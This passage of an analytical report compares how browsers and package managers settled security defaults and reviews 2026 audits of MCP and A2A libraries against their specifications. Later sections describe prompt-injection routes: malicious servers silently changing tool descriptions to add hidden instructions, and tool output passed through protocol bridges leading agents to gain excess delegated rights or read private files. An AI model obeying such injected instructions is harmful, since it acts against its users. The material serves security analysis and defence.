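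The tests also have limits. Chrome's proposal form includes a question about whether web-platform-tests fully cover a new feature. For the SameSite default, the answer was that "tentative" tests were available, because the standard didn't yet include the new behaviour. West, a Google engineer and one of the cookie standard's editors, reported in 2020 that some cookie tests were difficult to reproduce in the shared collection. Khodayari and Pellegrino compared 14 browsers with the draft standard and found that none followed it completely, identifying seven kinds of departure. MCP's requirement for a test before a change becomes final resembles the WHATWG's, and MCP's maintainers can expect similar gaps where behaviour is hard to test.

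### Browser makers and agent hosts

One objection to settling security through browser defaults is that a few companies can impose their choices on everyone. Chrome accounts for roughly two-thirds of web browsing, and Microsoft's Edge and several other browsers use the same engine. When Chromium's developers proposed the SameSite default, Apple hadn't given a position. Firefox was working on the same change but still treated unlabelled cookies as None when Khodayari and Pellegrino tested it. Google went ahead anyway. Microsoft had the engineers to find the login problem and enough influence to get an exception, while owners of small websites mainly had to rely on a warning in the developer tools.

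A browser maker's interests can also differ from its users'. Apple's Safari has blocked all third-party cookies since March 2020. Google, which earns most of its money from advertising, announced that year that Chrome would phase them out, then postponed the plan several times and abandoned it in 2024. Self-interest wasn't its only motive, since rival advertising companies had complained that the change would strengthen Google, and in 2022 Britain's competition authority obtained legally binding commitments about how Google would proceed. But Google changed one cookie default within about a year and left another in place for decades, and users had little say in either decision.

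Even so, the alternatives did worse. When protection was left to website owners, most of their CSP policies didn't work, and Do Not Track, which relied on their voluntary cooperation, failed too. Google's power over SameSite seems to have done more good than harm. This was partly because Google's reviewers demanded evidence and the company was willing to stop when the timing was bad, though nobody could have forced it to do either.

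Agent hosts, like browsers, stand between the user and software from strangers, and they can withhold something server developers want. A host could, for example, treat every unlabelled tool as one that might delete data, and ask the user before running it. As with SameSite, this would protect users even when a server's developers had done nothing, and it would give developers who disliked the extra prompts a reason to add labels.

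The comparison no longer holds once developers write the labels. A developer who marks a site's cookies None mostly weakens that site's own protection, and so has some reason to be careful, but the developer of a malicious server loses nothing by mislabelling a tool. A host therefore has to combine its default with some way of deciding which servers to trust, such as a reviewed directory.

Host makers also have less control over their ecosystem than browser makers do. Writing a competitive browser engine takes hundreds of engineers, and only three engines matter, those of Chrome, Safari and Firefox. Any competent developer can build an MCP host with an official library, and a company can run one internally that no outsider sees. A strict default in Claude or ChatGPT wouldn't protect people who use other hosts. The official libraries are more like browser engines, because many unrelated products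 share them. But browsers update themselves, which let Chrome apply its new default to nearly all its users within weeks, while library maintainers have to wait for the owners of each program to upgrade.

Competition may also push hosts in a different direction. The SameSite default mostly broke advertising features, so few users had a reason to change browsers. But approval prompts interrupt users, and people who want an agent to work unattended may well choose a host that prompts them less often. The makers of the largest hosts could probably agree on a common minimum, as browser makers do at the WHATWG, but each would have to trust the others to keep to it.

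Dominant hosts therefore have power over their own users comparable to a browser maker's, particularly through consent screens and the choice of which servers to list. They have much less power over tool servers in general. A host can refuse a server that breaks a visible rule, but it can't see whether the server stores passwords safely or checks permissions properly, just as Chrome couldn't repair sites that used GET requests to change data. Dominant hosts would have more influence if a few of them handled most tool calls, because server developers would then have to satisfy those hosts or lose most of their users.

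## How package managers settled their security defaults

A new release of a library protects only the programs whose owners install it, and most developers install libraries with a package manager, a tool that downloads a package and the packages it depends on from a registry. JavaScript developers mostly use npm, which has a registry of the same name, and Python developers mostly use pip, which downloads from the Python Package Index (PyPI). Anyone can publish to either registry, so their operators have long had to decide how far users should trust what strangers upload. Operators of registries for agent tools and skills now face the same decision.

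For about sixteen years, npm ran code from newly downloaded packages without prompting the user. Python's developers accepted a detailed written design for securing PyPI that has apparently never been deployed. They later approved another that was in use within months.

### The worm that npm heard about in 2016

An npm package can contain install scripts, commands that npm runs during installation. Authors use them to compile code for the user's computer or to download extra files. A script has the same access as the person running npm, so it can read that person's files and saved passwords.

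In January 2016 Sam Saccone told npm that a worm, a program that copies itself, could use install scripts to spread across most of the registry. CERT/CC's advisory *npm fails to restrict the actions of malicious npm packages* (VU#319816, 2016) described how. An attacker first persuades a developer to install an infected package. The package's install script uses the developer's npm login, which stays active until the developer logs out, to publish a new package containing the worm. It then adds that package as a dependency to everything else the developer maintains and publishes each one again as a bug fix. Many projects accept bug fixes automatically, so one that specifies version `^1.4.0` of a package will also accept 1.4.1. Anyone who then installs one of the altered packages runs the worm too.

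Four days after Saccone's report, npm confirmed that the software worked as intended. In its statement for the advisory, npm called install scripts intrinsic to how it operates. It argued that any measure short of disabling them would mean trying to predict what each script will do. It compared this to the halting problem, which no program can solve in general. If a worm appeared, npm would stop all publishing and withdraw the infected versions. In *Package install scripts vulnerability*, npm told worried users to turn scripts off with `--ignore-scripts`.

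Bruant (2016), in *Defeating the npm worm*, objected that npm's response did not change any defaults and so didn't really address the threat. Snyk's *How to prevent malicious packages* (2016) described the problem as more an insecure default than a vulnerability.

The halting problem was a weak reason to keep running scripts by default. npm could have blocked every script and let users approve the packages they trusted, without predicting what any script would do. Its existing option turned off all scripts, including those a project needed. npm still recommended that option after attackers compromised some packages of the code checker ESLint in 2018. In a blog post comparing package ecosystems, Robert reports almost never having seen it enabled in production. That is only one engineer's experience, but it is consistent with how rarely people changed their browsers' cookie settings.

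In September 2025 the Shai-Hulud worm spread through npm in much the way Saccone had described. Stopping publication can halt a worm like this but can't recover the credentials it has already stolen.

### An install before and after npm 12

The rival package manager pnpm, which installs from the same registry as npm, changed the default first. Since version 10, released in January 2025, it has run a dependency's install scripts only if the project lists that package as allowed. GitHub, which has owned npm since 2020, followed in July 2026 with npm 12.

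Suppose a developer adds a charting package that depends on 40 others. Under npm 11, the installation goes like this:

1. npm chooses a version of each of the 41 packages.
2. It downloads and unpacks them.
3. It runs any install scripts they contain. It also compiles any package that has a file called `binding.gyp`, even if the package lists no script.

One malicious package among the 41 can therefore run code before the developer has used any of them. Under npm 12 there are more checks, which GitHub (2026) described in advance:

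1. npm chooses the versions but refuses any package that comes from a Git repository or a web address instead of a registry, unless the developer has allowed this.
2. It downloads and unpacks the packages.
3. It looks for approvals in `package.json`, the project's configuration file, and skips every script and compilation that lacks one.
4. The developer can list what npm skipped, approve the trusted packages and save the approvals with the project, so that colleagues and build machines use them too.

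The first check closes a hole in npm's old advice. According to GitHub's *npm bulk trusted publishing config and script security now generally available* (2026), a package from a Git repository could include a settings file that changed which program npm ran as Git. An attacker could use this to run code even when the user had chosen `--ignore-scripts`. The new default in pnpm 10 had a similar hole. GitLab's *CVE-2025-69264* (2026) records that packages from Git could still run some scripts while pnpm was fetching them. Version 10.26 fixed this.

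Gooding, who writes for the security company Socket, reports in *npm v12 Ships With Install Scripts Off by Default* (2026) that almost every worm and credential stealer on npm since late 2025 ran during installation. Gooding's examples include a series of attacks that used a small `binding.gyp` file to get past scanners that looked only for scripts. npm 12 also blocks this method.

Blocking install scripts doesn't stop a malicious package from doing harm when an application loads it, as npm pointed out in 2016. Attackers will probably use this method more now, although it won't affect machines that install a package without running it. It also doesn't stop an attacker from taking over a maintainer's account and publishing a malicious version, whose install script will run in any project that has already approved every version of the package. npm's approval tool lists the commands waiting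 for approval but not what they do, such as whether they use the network, so developers may well approve them without checking.

### Why the old default was hard to reverse

By 2026, many legitimate packages relied on install scripts. Playwright, which controls web browsers for automated tests, uses one to download files, and the image library sharp may need compiling. When npm 12 skips a compilation, the installation still succeeds, and the program fails only later, when it tries to load the missing code. One affected package provides bcrypt, the password hash function that two students in the password experiments abandoned for a weaker one. Other developers have a reason to make the same switch if bcrypt's compilation is skipped.

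GitHub softened the change in several ways. npm 12 prints a warning when it skips a script, and only projects that choose a stricter setting get an error. Earlier releases warned developers about what would stop working. In February 2026, GitHub added an option to block Git packages and urged people to use it, but left it off by default "for backward compatibility". GitHub therefore kept for another five months a default it knew to be unsafe. It also dropped a plan to treat unknown settings in npm's configuration files as errors, because Gooding says those errors would have made upgrading harder.

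Many people get npm as part of Node.js, the program that runs JavaScript outside a browser, so they don't receive a new default until Node.js includes it. Node.js 26.7, which came out after npm 12, still contained npm 11.19.0, and so did a release in the older Node.js 24 series. That version of npm warns about install scripts but still runs them. The npm team has asked to put version 12 into both series. The share of owners who upgrade mattered most in the comparison between a new default and a stronger MUST, and for npm much of that share depends on the Node.js release team.

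The change was easier for pnpm because developers choose it deliberately and its maintainers could break some projects without affecting everyone who uses Node.js. *pnpm 10.0.0 Blocks Lifecycle Scripts by Default* (Gooding, 2025) reported a debate over compatibility, but there is no sign that users left in large numbers. *pnpm in 2025* (Kochan, 2025) reported that downloads doubled that year, although automated systems account for many downloads and pnpm might have grown faster without the change. Package authors had eighteen months to adapt to pnpm's rule before npm followed, which probably made npm's change less disruptive for its users.

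Some package managers never had to reverse their defaults on running package code. Robert points out that Composer, which installs PHP packages, has never run scripts from dependencies, and Go's tools don't run package code during installation either. Their designers made that choice before thousands of packages could come to rely on running code at install time.

### Waiting periods for new releases

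Delaying the installation of new releases protects against malicious code anywhere in a package, because it gives people time to find the code first. pnpm added an optional setting for this in September 2025. In *pnpm 10.16*, Kochan gave several recent attacks as the reason and wrote that in most such cases the registry removes the malicious versions within an hour. Version 11 made a one-day wait the default in April 2026, though users can turn it off (Kochan, *pnpm 11.0*). npm added a similar setting in February 2026 but left it off by default.

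| Protection | pnpm | npm |
|---|---|---|
| Install scripts blocked by default | January 2025 | July 2026 |
| Waiting period available | September 2025 | February 2026 |
| Waiting period on by default | April 2026 | No |

Robert says that a waiting period that is off by default might as well not exist for most projects. Wiggers (2026) reports in *Pip 26.1 Ships Dependency Cooldowns and Experimental Lockfile Support* that pip also gained an optional waiting period in May 2026.

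PyPI's response times give a rough idea of how much it can help to wait a day after a package is published. PyPI dealt with 66 per cent of malware reports within four hours and 92 per cent within 24 (PyPI 2025). These times are measured from the report, which may come long after publication, so a one-day wait would have been long enough in at most 92 per cent of cases.

The benefit also depends on somebody examining packages during the wait. If every project waited a day, no early victims would raise the alarm, and detection would depend on security companies and automatic scanning. npm's registry now does some of this scanning itself. GitHub's *npm publish-time malware scanning and dual-use metadata* (2026) announced that the registry would scan each package before making it available, which typically takes about five minutes.

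A waiting period delays security fixes as well as attacks. *How pnpm's minimumReleaseAgeExclude Helped with Emergency Security Updates* (Shigeoka, 2025) describes a project whose one-day wait held up an urgent update until the team exempted the package. pnpm 11 can add such exemptions automatically when it fixes known vulnerabilities. The default wait can also conflict with other tools. Classmethod's *pnpm v11 minimumReleaseAge Causes Dependabot CI Failures* describes an update bot that selected a package version only a few hours old, which pnpm then rejected during the project's automatic tests.

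The package managers also never agreed on a name or unit for the setting. mcollina's *Configuring minimum release age across npm, pnpm, and yarn* lists three names and two units. npm counts in days, while pnpm and Yarn count in minutes. A developer who copies pnpm's value of 1440 into npm's setting sets a wait of almost four years, and one who copies a 1 from npm to pnpm sets a wait of one minute. Kochan admits in *pnpm 12.0* that pnpm also silently ignored a misspelled setting before version 12. A shared specification could have prevented the confusion over units, and developers who keep pnpm's default don't have to type anything.

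### PEP 458's long wait

Python's developers propose changes in documents called Python Enhancement Proposals (PEPs). In September 2013, after an attacker had broken into the wikis on Python's website and destroyed their data, *PEP 458* (Kuppusamy, Diaz and colleagues, 2013) proposed protecting PyPI's downloads with The Update Framework (TUF).

An ordinary signature shows that a file is genuine, but not that it is current. Suppose version 2.0 of a package has a security hole and version 2.1 fixes it. An attacker who controls a server that delivers PyPI's files can keep offering 2.0, whose signature is still valid, and the user's computer will never detect that 2.1 exists.

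Under TUF, PyPI would frequently sign a small, short-lived file called the timestamp. The timestamp identifies the latest snapshot, which lists the current versions of PyPI's other signed records, and those records contain a cryptographic fingerprint of every package file. An installer would check each step before accepting a download. An attacker who served an old snapshot couldn't produce a fresh timestamp for it, so the installer would notice when the last genuine timestamp expired. A separate root file lists the keys that may sign each record, which lets PyPI replace a stolen key.

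PEP 458 uses the same normative keywords as MCP's specification. For example, new versions of pip SHOULD check downloads against signed repository metadata by default, and should offer an option to skip the check with a deliberately off-putting name, `--unsafely-disable-package-verification`.

Python's developers deferred PEP 458 in early 2019 because of the amount of work involved, and the Python Software Foundation later found funding. VMware (2022) published an implementer's account of a first version for PyPI's development environment. EuroPython's *PEP 458 a solution not only for PyPI* explains that the implementers then built a separate service so that PyPI wouldn't have to take on a large amount of new code. At a conference in July 2024, Pühringer and Kairo's *It's happening* (2024) reported that PEP 458 still hadn't reached production.

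PyPI doesn't seem to have launched TUF since. The separate service had its first stable release in August 2025, and de Araujo (2025), in *RSTUF v1.0.0 Release*, called it ready for production use. However, PyPI's review of that year lists many security improvements but not TUF. The proposal's official status is still "Accepted", whereas a PEP normally becomes "Final" once its implementation is complete.

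### PEP 740 and the publishing tool

PEP 740 lets a project publish a signed statement, called an attestation, with each package file. The attestation links the file to the source repository and automated process that produced it.

PyPI introduced trusted publishing in 2023. Before that, projects that published packages automatically stored a long-lived PyPI token, a kind of password that an attacker could steal. With trusted publishing, a maintainer tells PyPI once which repository and workflow (a set of automated steps that a service such as GitHub runs) may publish the package. Each time the workflow runs, GitHub confirms the workflow's identity to PyPI, which issues a token that soon expires.

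To create an attestation, the workflow presents the same kind of identity to Sigstore, a free public signing service, and receives a short-lived certificate, so the maintainer has no signing keys to manage. The workflow then signs the file's name and fingerprint and uploads the result with the file. PyPI checks that the signature is valid and comes from the publisher the project registered.

On 29 October 2024, the standard tool for publishing to PyPI from GitHub began generating attestations by default. *Attestations* (2024), by Trail of Bits, the security company that did much of the development, calls this a key design constraint. About 20,000 packages could now produce attestations without any change by their maintainers. Two weeks later, PyPI had received more than 20,000 attestations (PyPI 2024), but a single release can include many files, each with its own attestation, so far fewer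 than 20,000 packages may have used the feature by then. Of the 360 most downloaded packages, 18 had attestations. About two-thirds of the 360 hadn't published anything since the change. Of the roughly 120 that had, about 15 per cent had attestations.

In 2025, 17 per cent of uploads to PyPI included an attestation, or about 660,000 of more than 3.9 million new files. Slightly more than 20 per cent of uploads came through trusted publishing, so roughly four out of five of these probably had an attestation. The default seems to have worked well for projects that already used trusted publishing. It did little for the others, because a maintainer first has to register a publisher. More than 50,000 projects had registered one.

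PEP 740 required less new infrastructure and maintenance than PEP 458. PEP 458 required PyPI to sign records covering the whole registry, possibly every minute, and to keep its most important keys offline. PEP 740 could use identities that thousands of projects had already set up and a signing service that somebody else ran, and most of the new work for publishers took place inside a tool they already used. This difference explains PEP 740's success better than code or defaults do, since both proposals were written specifications and PEP 458 would have protected packages without any action by their authors. The text of PEP 740 still mattered because it gave PyPI a common format for attestations, and by the end of 2025 PyPI accepted them from every service that supported trusted publishing.

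### Signatures that installers don't check

PEP 740 doesn't require pip or any other installer to check attestations, though that step would protect most users. Trail of Bits said that attestations defend users only if somebody verifies them. Python had already run into this problem when Kuppusamy and colleagues wrote PEP 458. Installers were supposed to check PyPI's signatures on files from mirror sites, but none was known to do so. PyPI also found that many of the older signatures its users had uploaded couldn't be verified.

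Trail of Bits began work on letting plugins add verification to pip. In the forum thread *Ideas for client side package provenance checks*, a participant argued that defining a plugin system would be harder than finding experts to maintain the checks inside pip. For now, users mostly have to verify packages manually. ONNX, a project for exchanging machine-learning models, for example, tells its users to install a separate program and run it with the name of the expected repository.

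In March 2026, someone uploaded malicious versions of LiteLLM, a popular library for calling language models, directly to PyPI. The Python Developer Tooling Handbook's *Why pylock.toml Includes Digital Attestations* explains that the files had valid fingerprints but hadn't come from the project's normal release process. If earlier releases had attestations, an installer that had recorded where those releases came from could have stopped and asked the user. For JavaScript packages, pnpm already has an optional setting that refuses an update with weaker evidence of its origin than earlier versions had.

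Even a verified attestation does not show whether the code is safe. According to Gooding, the attackers behind several recent npm worms took over maintainers' accounts and published through the projects' legitimate processes, and some of the malicious packages had valid evidence of their origin.

### How far attacks explain the timing

npm's maintainers knew exactly how a worm could spread in 2016 but changed the default only after worms had done so. The two events are probably connected, although pnpm's example and pressure from users may also have contributed. Shai-Hulud can't explain why pnpm blocked install scripts, because that happened eight months earlier, but there had already been smaller attacks. InfoQ (2026) links the stricter defaults in pnpm 11 to months of attacks on packages.

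Attacks influenced PyPI's timing too. In July 2026 PyPI began rejecting new files for any release more than 14 days old, so that an attacker with a stolen token can't add a malicious file to a version people already trust. According to PyPI's *Releases now reject new files after 14 days* (2026), the idea was first raised in January 2024, during the discussion of PEP 740, and came up again in March 2026 after attackers compromised the LiteLLM and Telnyx packages. As far as PyPI knows, nobody has attacked an old release this way, so the rule probably wouldn't have stopped either attack. PyPI began enforcing the rule before Python's developers had approved PEP 694, the draft standard that will define it, and warned users not to rely on the behaviour yet.

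That rule was easy to adopt, since PyPI estimated that it would inconvenience only 56 of the 15,000 most downloaded projects. PEP 458 also followed a break-in, but it needed years of engineering. It doesn't protect maintainers' accounts, which recent attackers have mostly used to get in.

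## Audits of agent-protocol libraries against their specifications

A library gives the programs that use it only the checks its maintainers wrote. In 2026 three groups of researchers compared the official libraries of agent protocols with the specifications, rule by rule, and found that many rules were missing from the code. How much a missing rule matters depends on what it protects and who was supposed to enforce it. The researchers sometimes faulted a library for not doing something that the specification assigns to another party.

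### How an audit turns a rule into a test

*MCPGuard* (Sun, Liu and colleagues, 2026) audited the two most downloaded MCP libraries, for Python and TypeScript, against the November 2025 revision of the specification. That revision includes web pages in English and a machine-readable schema that lists the message fields.

One of those fields is `costPriority`. Under a feature called sampling, a server can ask the user's AI application to run its language model on the server's behalf, and `costPriority` tells the application how much the server cares about keeping the cost down. The schema limits it to numbers from 0 to 1. MCPGuard, the researchers' program, tests this rule in four steps:

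1. It reads the limit from the schema.
2. It finds the same field in the Python library, which defines it as an optional number with no upper or lower limit.
3. It sets the field to 1001 and passes it to the library's own code.
4. The library accepts the value, so MCPGuard records a conformance gap and saves a similar test for the maintainers to run after they change the code.

Rules written in English take more work to check. For example, a server can ask the user a question either through a form or by sending the user to a web page, and each client declares which of these it supports. The server must not use a method the client hasn't declared. A single message can't reveal a violation, because whether it is allowed depends on what the client declared. For such rules, MCPGuard picks out the functions that seem relevant and asks a language model, GPT-5.5, three times whether a check is missing.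 In this example, the library checked that the client accepted questions at all, but not which kind.

After looking at more of the surrounding code and running tests where they could, Sun and colleagues kept 5 of the 39 suspected violations flagged by the language model and 27 of the 44 that came from the schema. In one false alarm, a function seemed to accept requests before the connection was ready, but another layer of the library rejected them.

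### Gaps that the official tests missed

MCPGuard confirmed 13 gaps in the Python library and 19 in the TypeScript library, and the libraries' developers reproduced them.

| What the library fails to enforce | Python | TypeScript |
|---|---|---|
| An address, or a template for one, must be well formed | 5 | 14 |
| Encoded data must be valid | 2 | 0 |
| A number must be within its range | 3 | 0 |
| A required field must be present | 1 | 2 |
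| Rules about behaviour | 2 | 3 |
| **Total** | **13** | **19** |

Seven gaps occur in both libraries, so the 32 findings concern 25 different rules. Of these findings, 21 are missing format checks, in which the library accepts any text where the schema requires a specific format, such as a valid address. The two libraries use different tools to describe data, and each tool seems to have preserved different rules. The Python library checks many addresses that the TypeScript library treats as plain text, but it ignores the number ranges that the TypeScript library enforces. The maintainers probably dropped these rules by accident when translating the schema.

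Most of the gaps look minor. A server that sends a `costPriority` of 1001 is only stating a preference. Model Context Protocol also deprecated sampling in July 2026, although sampling will keep working for at least twelve months. A malformed address could do more damage if a program later opens or displays it. The gaps in behaviour may be more serious, since one concerns authorisation, but Sun and colleagues are withholding the details until the developers have fixed those gaps.

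Both libraries passed all 42 applicable checks in the official conformance suite. Neither that suite nor a second one, from Yaw Labs, exposed any of the 32 findings. The suites connect to a running server and mostly send it valid messages, so they rarely test how it handles invalid ones. A tester whose client uses the same library may not be able to send a malformed message, because the client can block it.

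This is a weakness of the existing tests, and better ones could fix much of it. Anyone can send a malformed address and see whether the other program rejects it, much as Durumeric and colleagues found vulnerable OpenSSL servers by sending an invalid heartbeat request. But 42 checks can't cover a specification in which MCPGuard counted 254 constraints on fields and 485 rules about behaviour, so a library can pass every official test and still break many of the rules.

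Sun and colleagues also sent three malformed addresses to 32 public TypeScript servers run by companies including Google, Microsoft and Adobe. All 32 accepted two of them, the website and icon addresses in the client's description of itself. The third was the address of a resource, such as a document, that the client asked to read. Of the 21 servers that let clients read resources, 15 rejected the address, five searched for the resource and reported that it didn't exist, and one accepted the request.

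Developers seem to have added their own checks for a value their servers use, and inherited the library's behaviour for values they rarely think about. However, Sun and colleagues had no comparison group, and servers built without the official library might accept the same malformed values. A stronger test would send servers built with the Python and TypeScript libraries malformed values for a field that the Python library checks and the TypeScript library doesn't.

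### 1,270 omissions in ten libraries

In *Compatibility at a Cost*, Yang, Bai and Lu (2026) covered more libraries with a looser test. They counted 275 clauses in the mid-2025 MCP specification and checked each one against all ten official libraries. Their program lists each function call in a library and the conditions under which it happens. A language model then reads the relevant code and judges whether the library implements the clause. The 2,750 checks cost $542 and flagged 1,270 omissions.

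Only 59 of the 275 clauses are unconditional duties. Another 78 use MUST but apply only in certain circumstances, for example when a client connects over HTTP, and the remaining 138 use weaker words. Yang and colleagues blame the omissions on this design. In their view, maintainers generally follow the core duties and leave out what the specification lets them leave out. Their own figures don't support this:

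| Type of clause | Clauses | Checks across ten libraries | Omissions | Share omitted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unconditional MUST | 59 | 590 | 275 | 47% |
| All others | 216 | 2,160 | 995 | 46% |

(The 995 is the sum of the figures for the ten libraries. The paper prints a total of 1,015.)

The libraries omitted MUST clauses, which state unconditional duties, about as often as other clauses, so stronger wording apparently did little to get a clause implemented. Omission rates varied much more by library. The four better-supported libraries now in Tier 1, for TypeScript, Python, Go and C#, lacked 32 per cent of the clauses on average, while the other six lacked 56 per cent. Yang and colleagues did their audit before MCP's maintainers began requiring tests for changes to observable behaviour, so a MUST may have more effect now.

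These figures are rough. Three experts reviewed 20 reported omissions from each of ten libraries and found that 172 of the 200 were real, but only 13 of the 20 from the Python library. The two audits also used different criteria. Sun and colleagues checked whether the library was responsible for each rule and kept only two gaps in the Python library's behaviour. Yang and colleagues listed 17 unconditional duties missing from an earlier version of it. Changes to the library and the specification may explain some of the difference, but Sun and colleagues' stricter view of what a library has to do probably explains more.

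The next step in the audit was to separate dangerous omissions from harmless ones. Yang and colleagues counted an omission as exploitable if it could let an attacker control what a message contains or when it is sent. A language model applied this test and marked 1,265 of the 1,270 omissions as exploitable. Nearly every rule in a message protocol concerns the content or timing of messages, so the test filters out almost nothing. MCPGuard's language model also often got this sort of judgement wrong, and the three experts reviewed only the omissions, not whether they were exploitable.

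The specification recommends letting users set how often programs send pings, short messages that check whether the other side is still there. The Python library had no such setting, so Yang and colleagues warned that an attacker could overload a program with pings. Maintainers gave the report a low priority. Under Model Context Protocol's *Security Policy*, the ability of a local server and its client to crash or overload each other doesn't count as a vulnerability if that is the only harm. A local server already runs code on the user's computer, so an attacker who controls it can do worse.

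The other omission concerned access tokens, the temporary passes a client receives when it logs in. A client must not send a server a token issued by another server's login service, because a dishonest server could misuse it. The Python client checked only that it had an unexpired token. Maintainers gave this report their highest priority. The July 2026 revision tightened a related rule by tying a client's own credentials to the login service that issued them.

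Yang and colleagues submitted 26 reports, and maintainers acknowledged 20.

| Recipient | Reports | Acknowledged |
|---|---|---|
| MCP's confidential security channel | 3 | 3 |
| Python library | 20 | 15 |
| Go library | 2 | 1 |
| TypeScript library | 1 | 1 |

The researchers call the 26 a random sample, but most of them concern one library, so they are weak evidence about the other nine. The public reports left out how an attacker might use each omission. Maintainers who labelled a report "ready for work" agreed that something was missing, but not necessarily that it was dangerous. They marked the other five Python reports as duplicates of planned work on conformance tests, and invited the researchers to contribute tests that demonstrate the failures.

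### Whether a malicious server would announce its own changes

The main example in *Compatibility at a Cost* concerns tools that change after a user has approved them. Under the specification, a server that declares it will announce changes to its tool list SHOULD notify its clients when the list changes. The TypeScript library sends this notice automatically when a developer changes a tool. The Python library had a function for sending it, but the code that adds a tool never called that function. Yang and colleagues argue that a malicious server could therefore add hidden instructions to a tool's description without the client or the user noticing.

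The example doesn't work if, as Yang and colleagues assume, the attacker controls the server. The server is responsible for sending the notice, so an attacker using the TypeScript library could remove the line that sends it, or write a server without any official library. Changing SHOULD to MUST wouldn't help either, because someone trying to deceive the user has no reason to obey.

The notice wouldn't necessarily warn anyone even if the server did send it. It only signals that the list has changed, and the client has to request the list again to get the new description. A client that does so promptly but doesn't compare the old and new descriptions will give the model the hidden instructions sooner.

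Clients handle the notice differently. In a forum post titled *MCP*, a user of the coding tool Cursor reported that its command-line version ignored the notice and kept the old list until the user restarted the session. *Why MCP security is different* cites a 2025 finding by Elastic Security Labs that most clients didn't ask for approval again when a description changed.

To protect the user, the host has to keep a copy of the description the user approved, compare it with each new one, and ask for approval again if they differ. It can do this every time it fetches the list, whether or not it has received a notice. A useful rule would therefore apply to the host, which the attacker doesn't control.

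The missing notice still matters in some cases. Users of an honest server may be left with an outdated list of tools. An attacker might also gain access to the database from which a server loads its tool descriptions, but not to the server's code. A library that sends the notice automatically would then announce the attacker's change. When Yang and colleagues reported the problem, MCP's security team agreed that announcing changes was "a best practice".

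The July 2026 revision kept the recommendation, but only subscribed clients now receive the notice. Model Context Protocol's documentation for the Python library now includes an example client that subscribes to tool changes. A client that doesn't subscribe has to rely on fetching the list again after the lifetime stated by the server expires.

### What AgentRFC and AgentThread tested

*AgentRFC* (Zheng and Zhang, 2026) sets out 11 principles that any agent protocol ought to guarantee. For example, an agent shouldn't be able to pass on more rights than it received, and closing a session should cancel its credentials. A few months later, Zheng and Zhang expanded the work with three colleagues in a system called AgentThread, described in *Formal Security Analysis of Agent Protocol Composition* (Zheng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026).

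Both studies cover MCP, A2A and three smaller protocols, one of which connects code editors to coding agents. The researchers turn the relevant clauses of each specification into a simplified mathematical model. They then use a model checker, a program that tries every possible order of events up to a fixed limit, to search for a sequence that breaks one of the principles. Where possible, they replay that sequence against a real library.

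For MCP, the model checker found a very short sequence in which a client opens a session and receives a credential, the session closes, and nobody cancels the credential. The sequence needs no attacker and doesn't break the specification, which recommended limits on a token's lifetime but didn't require anyone to cancel it at the end of a session. MCP has since abolished sessions, so a rule requiring cancellation would now need a different trigger.

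| | AgentRFC | AgentThread |
|---|---|---|
| Findings about the specifications | 33 | 35 |
| Tests of libraries and servers | 42 | 80 |
| Failures when protocols were combined | 20 of 21 | 30 of 43 |

AgentThread's 35 findings come from 45 cases in which a principle applied to a protocol. MCP failed all ten principles that applied to it. Tests of code supported 12 of the findings, and the other 23 concern only the specifications.

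A failure in these audits often means that the specification lacks a protection the researchers think it should contain. Zheng and colleagues label each finding by whether the specification requires the protection, recommends it or doesn't mention it, and they call a failure a violation only if it breaks a MUST requirement. In A2A, for instance, an agent can delegate a task along with more rights than the agent itself was given. This is a design weakness rather than a violation, because A2A's specification sets no limit on delegated rights.

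To study combinations, the researchers joined two protocols through a bridge, a program that passes information between them. In one model, the bridge, which neither protocol's own rules cover, passes the output of an MCP tool to agents that delegate work through A2A. Instructions hidden in that output can then lead to an agent receiving more rights than anyone originally granted it, with no complete record of how.

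AgentThread checked 43 such obligations across eight pairs of protocols, including MCP servers that pass requests to other MCP servers, and 30 failed. That failure rate of 70 per cent is lower than the 95 per cent in AgentRFC, but the later results may not be more favourable, because 12 of the 43 obligations are controls, which check, for example, that a bridge doesn't invent a login. If all 12 held, 30 of the other 31 failed.

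Most of the 30 failures exist only in the models. Zheng and colleagues ran nine tests outside the models, covering two of the eight pairs, and about half of those tests relied on inspecting code without running it. A real bridge could also include protections that neither specification requires. The models are therefore good evidence of what the specifications permit but not of how often products fail, and Zheng and colleagues warn against reading the results as estimates of prevalence.

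### Who has to sanitise tool output

Zheng and colleagues treat one MCP finding as a direct breach of the specification. Servers MUST "sanitize tool outputs", which means removing or neutralising anything harmful in them. The official library has no code for this, and five test inputs containing hidden instructions passed through it unchanged.

But the duty falls on servers, and a server consists of the library plus the code the server's author writes. The Model Context Protocol also requires servers to validate inputs, control access and limit the rate of calls. A library has no information about which employees may read the payroll, so the server's author has to decide who gets access. The same applies to output, because only the author knows what a tool should return.

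Even the author may not know how to comply, because a language model has no fixed rules about which text forms a command. Databases do have such rules, so programmers can make text safe for them. An article about prompt injection may contain the same sentences as an attack, and a tool for reviewing code has to return comments exactly as written. A library that removed every suspicious sentence would break legitimate tools and still miss attacks in unfamiliar wording.

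The tests of the library therefore don't establish that it breaks the specification. The researchers' tests of three official example servers are better evidence, because MCP's developers wrote those servers in full and can't pass the duty to another author. Hidden instructions got through those servers too. A library could still make the author's job easier, for instance by providing a standard place for a function that cleans the output, or by removing invisible characters unless the author opts out.

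The host can better prevent the resulting harm. It has the user's request and the list of connected servers, so it can stop and ask the user when a request to summarise a web page leads to the deletion of a file. Yet the specification only recommends that clients validate results before the model sees them, which gives the stronger duty to the party with less information. The overview of the November 2025 revision, from Model Context Protocol (2025), addresses its security guidance to "all implementors", which leaves open how they should divide the work.

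No conformance test can settle this until somebody defines "sanitised output". A narrow rule about invisible characters would be easy to test but would stop only some attacks.

### Text silent, text ignored, nobody responsible

The audits put very different failures under the same heading of gaps. It helps to separate them by what would repair them.

| Failure | Example | Who could repair it |
|---|---|---|
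| The text is silent | A2A sets no limit on the rights an agent may pass on | The specification's editors |
| The text is ignored | The Python client didn't check who had issued a token | The library's maintainers |
| Nobody is responsible | A web page fetched through one server leads an agent to read a private file through another | The developer of the host or bridge, if somebody gives them the duty |

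It is hard to show that a specification omits something, because a reader may miss the relevant text. Syed (2026), in *Security Considerations for Model Context Protocol (MCP) Implementations in AI Agent Systems*, a draft submitted to the IETF, states that MCP defines no normative security requirements, but the four duties on servers refute that. Zheng and Zhang had similar trouble with ANP. In AgentRFC, they called it the Agent Negotiation Protocol and judged its specification the least mature of the five. In the later study, it is the Agent Network Protocol and has the strongest built-in security mechanisms of the five.

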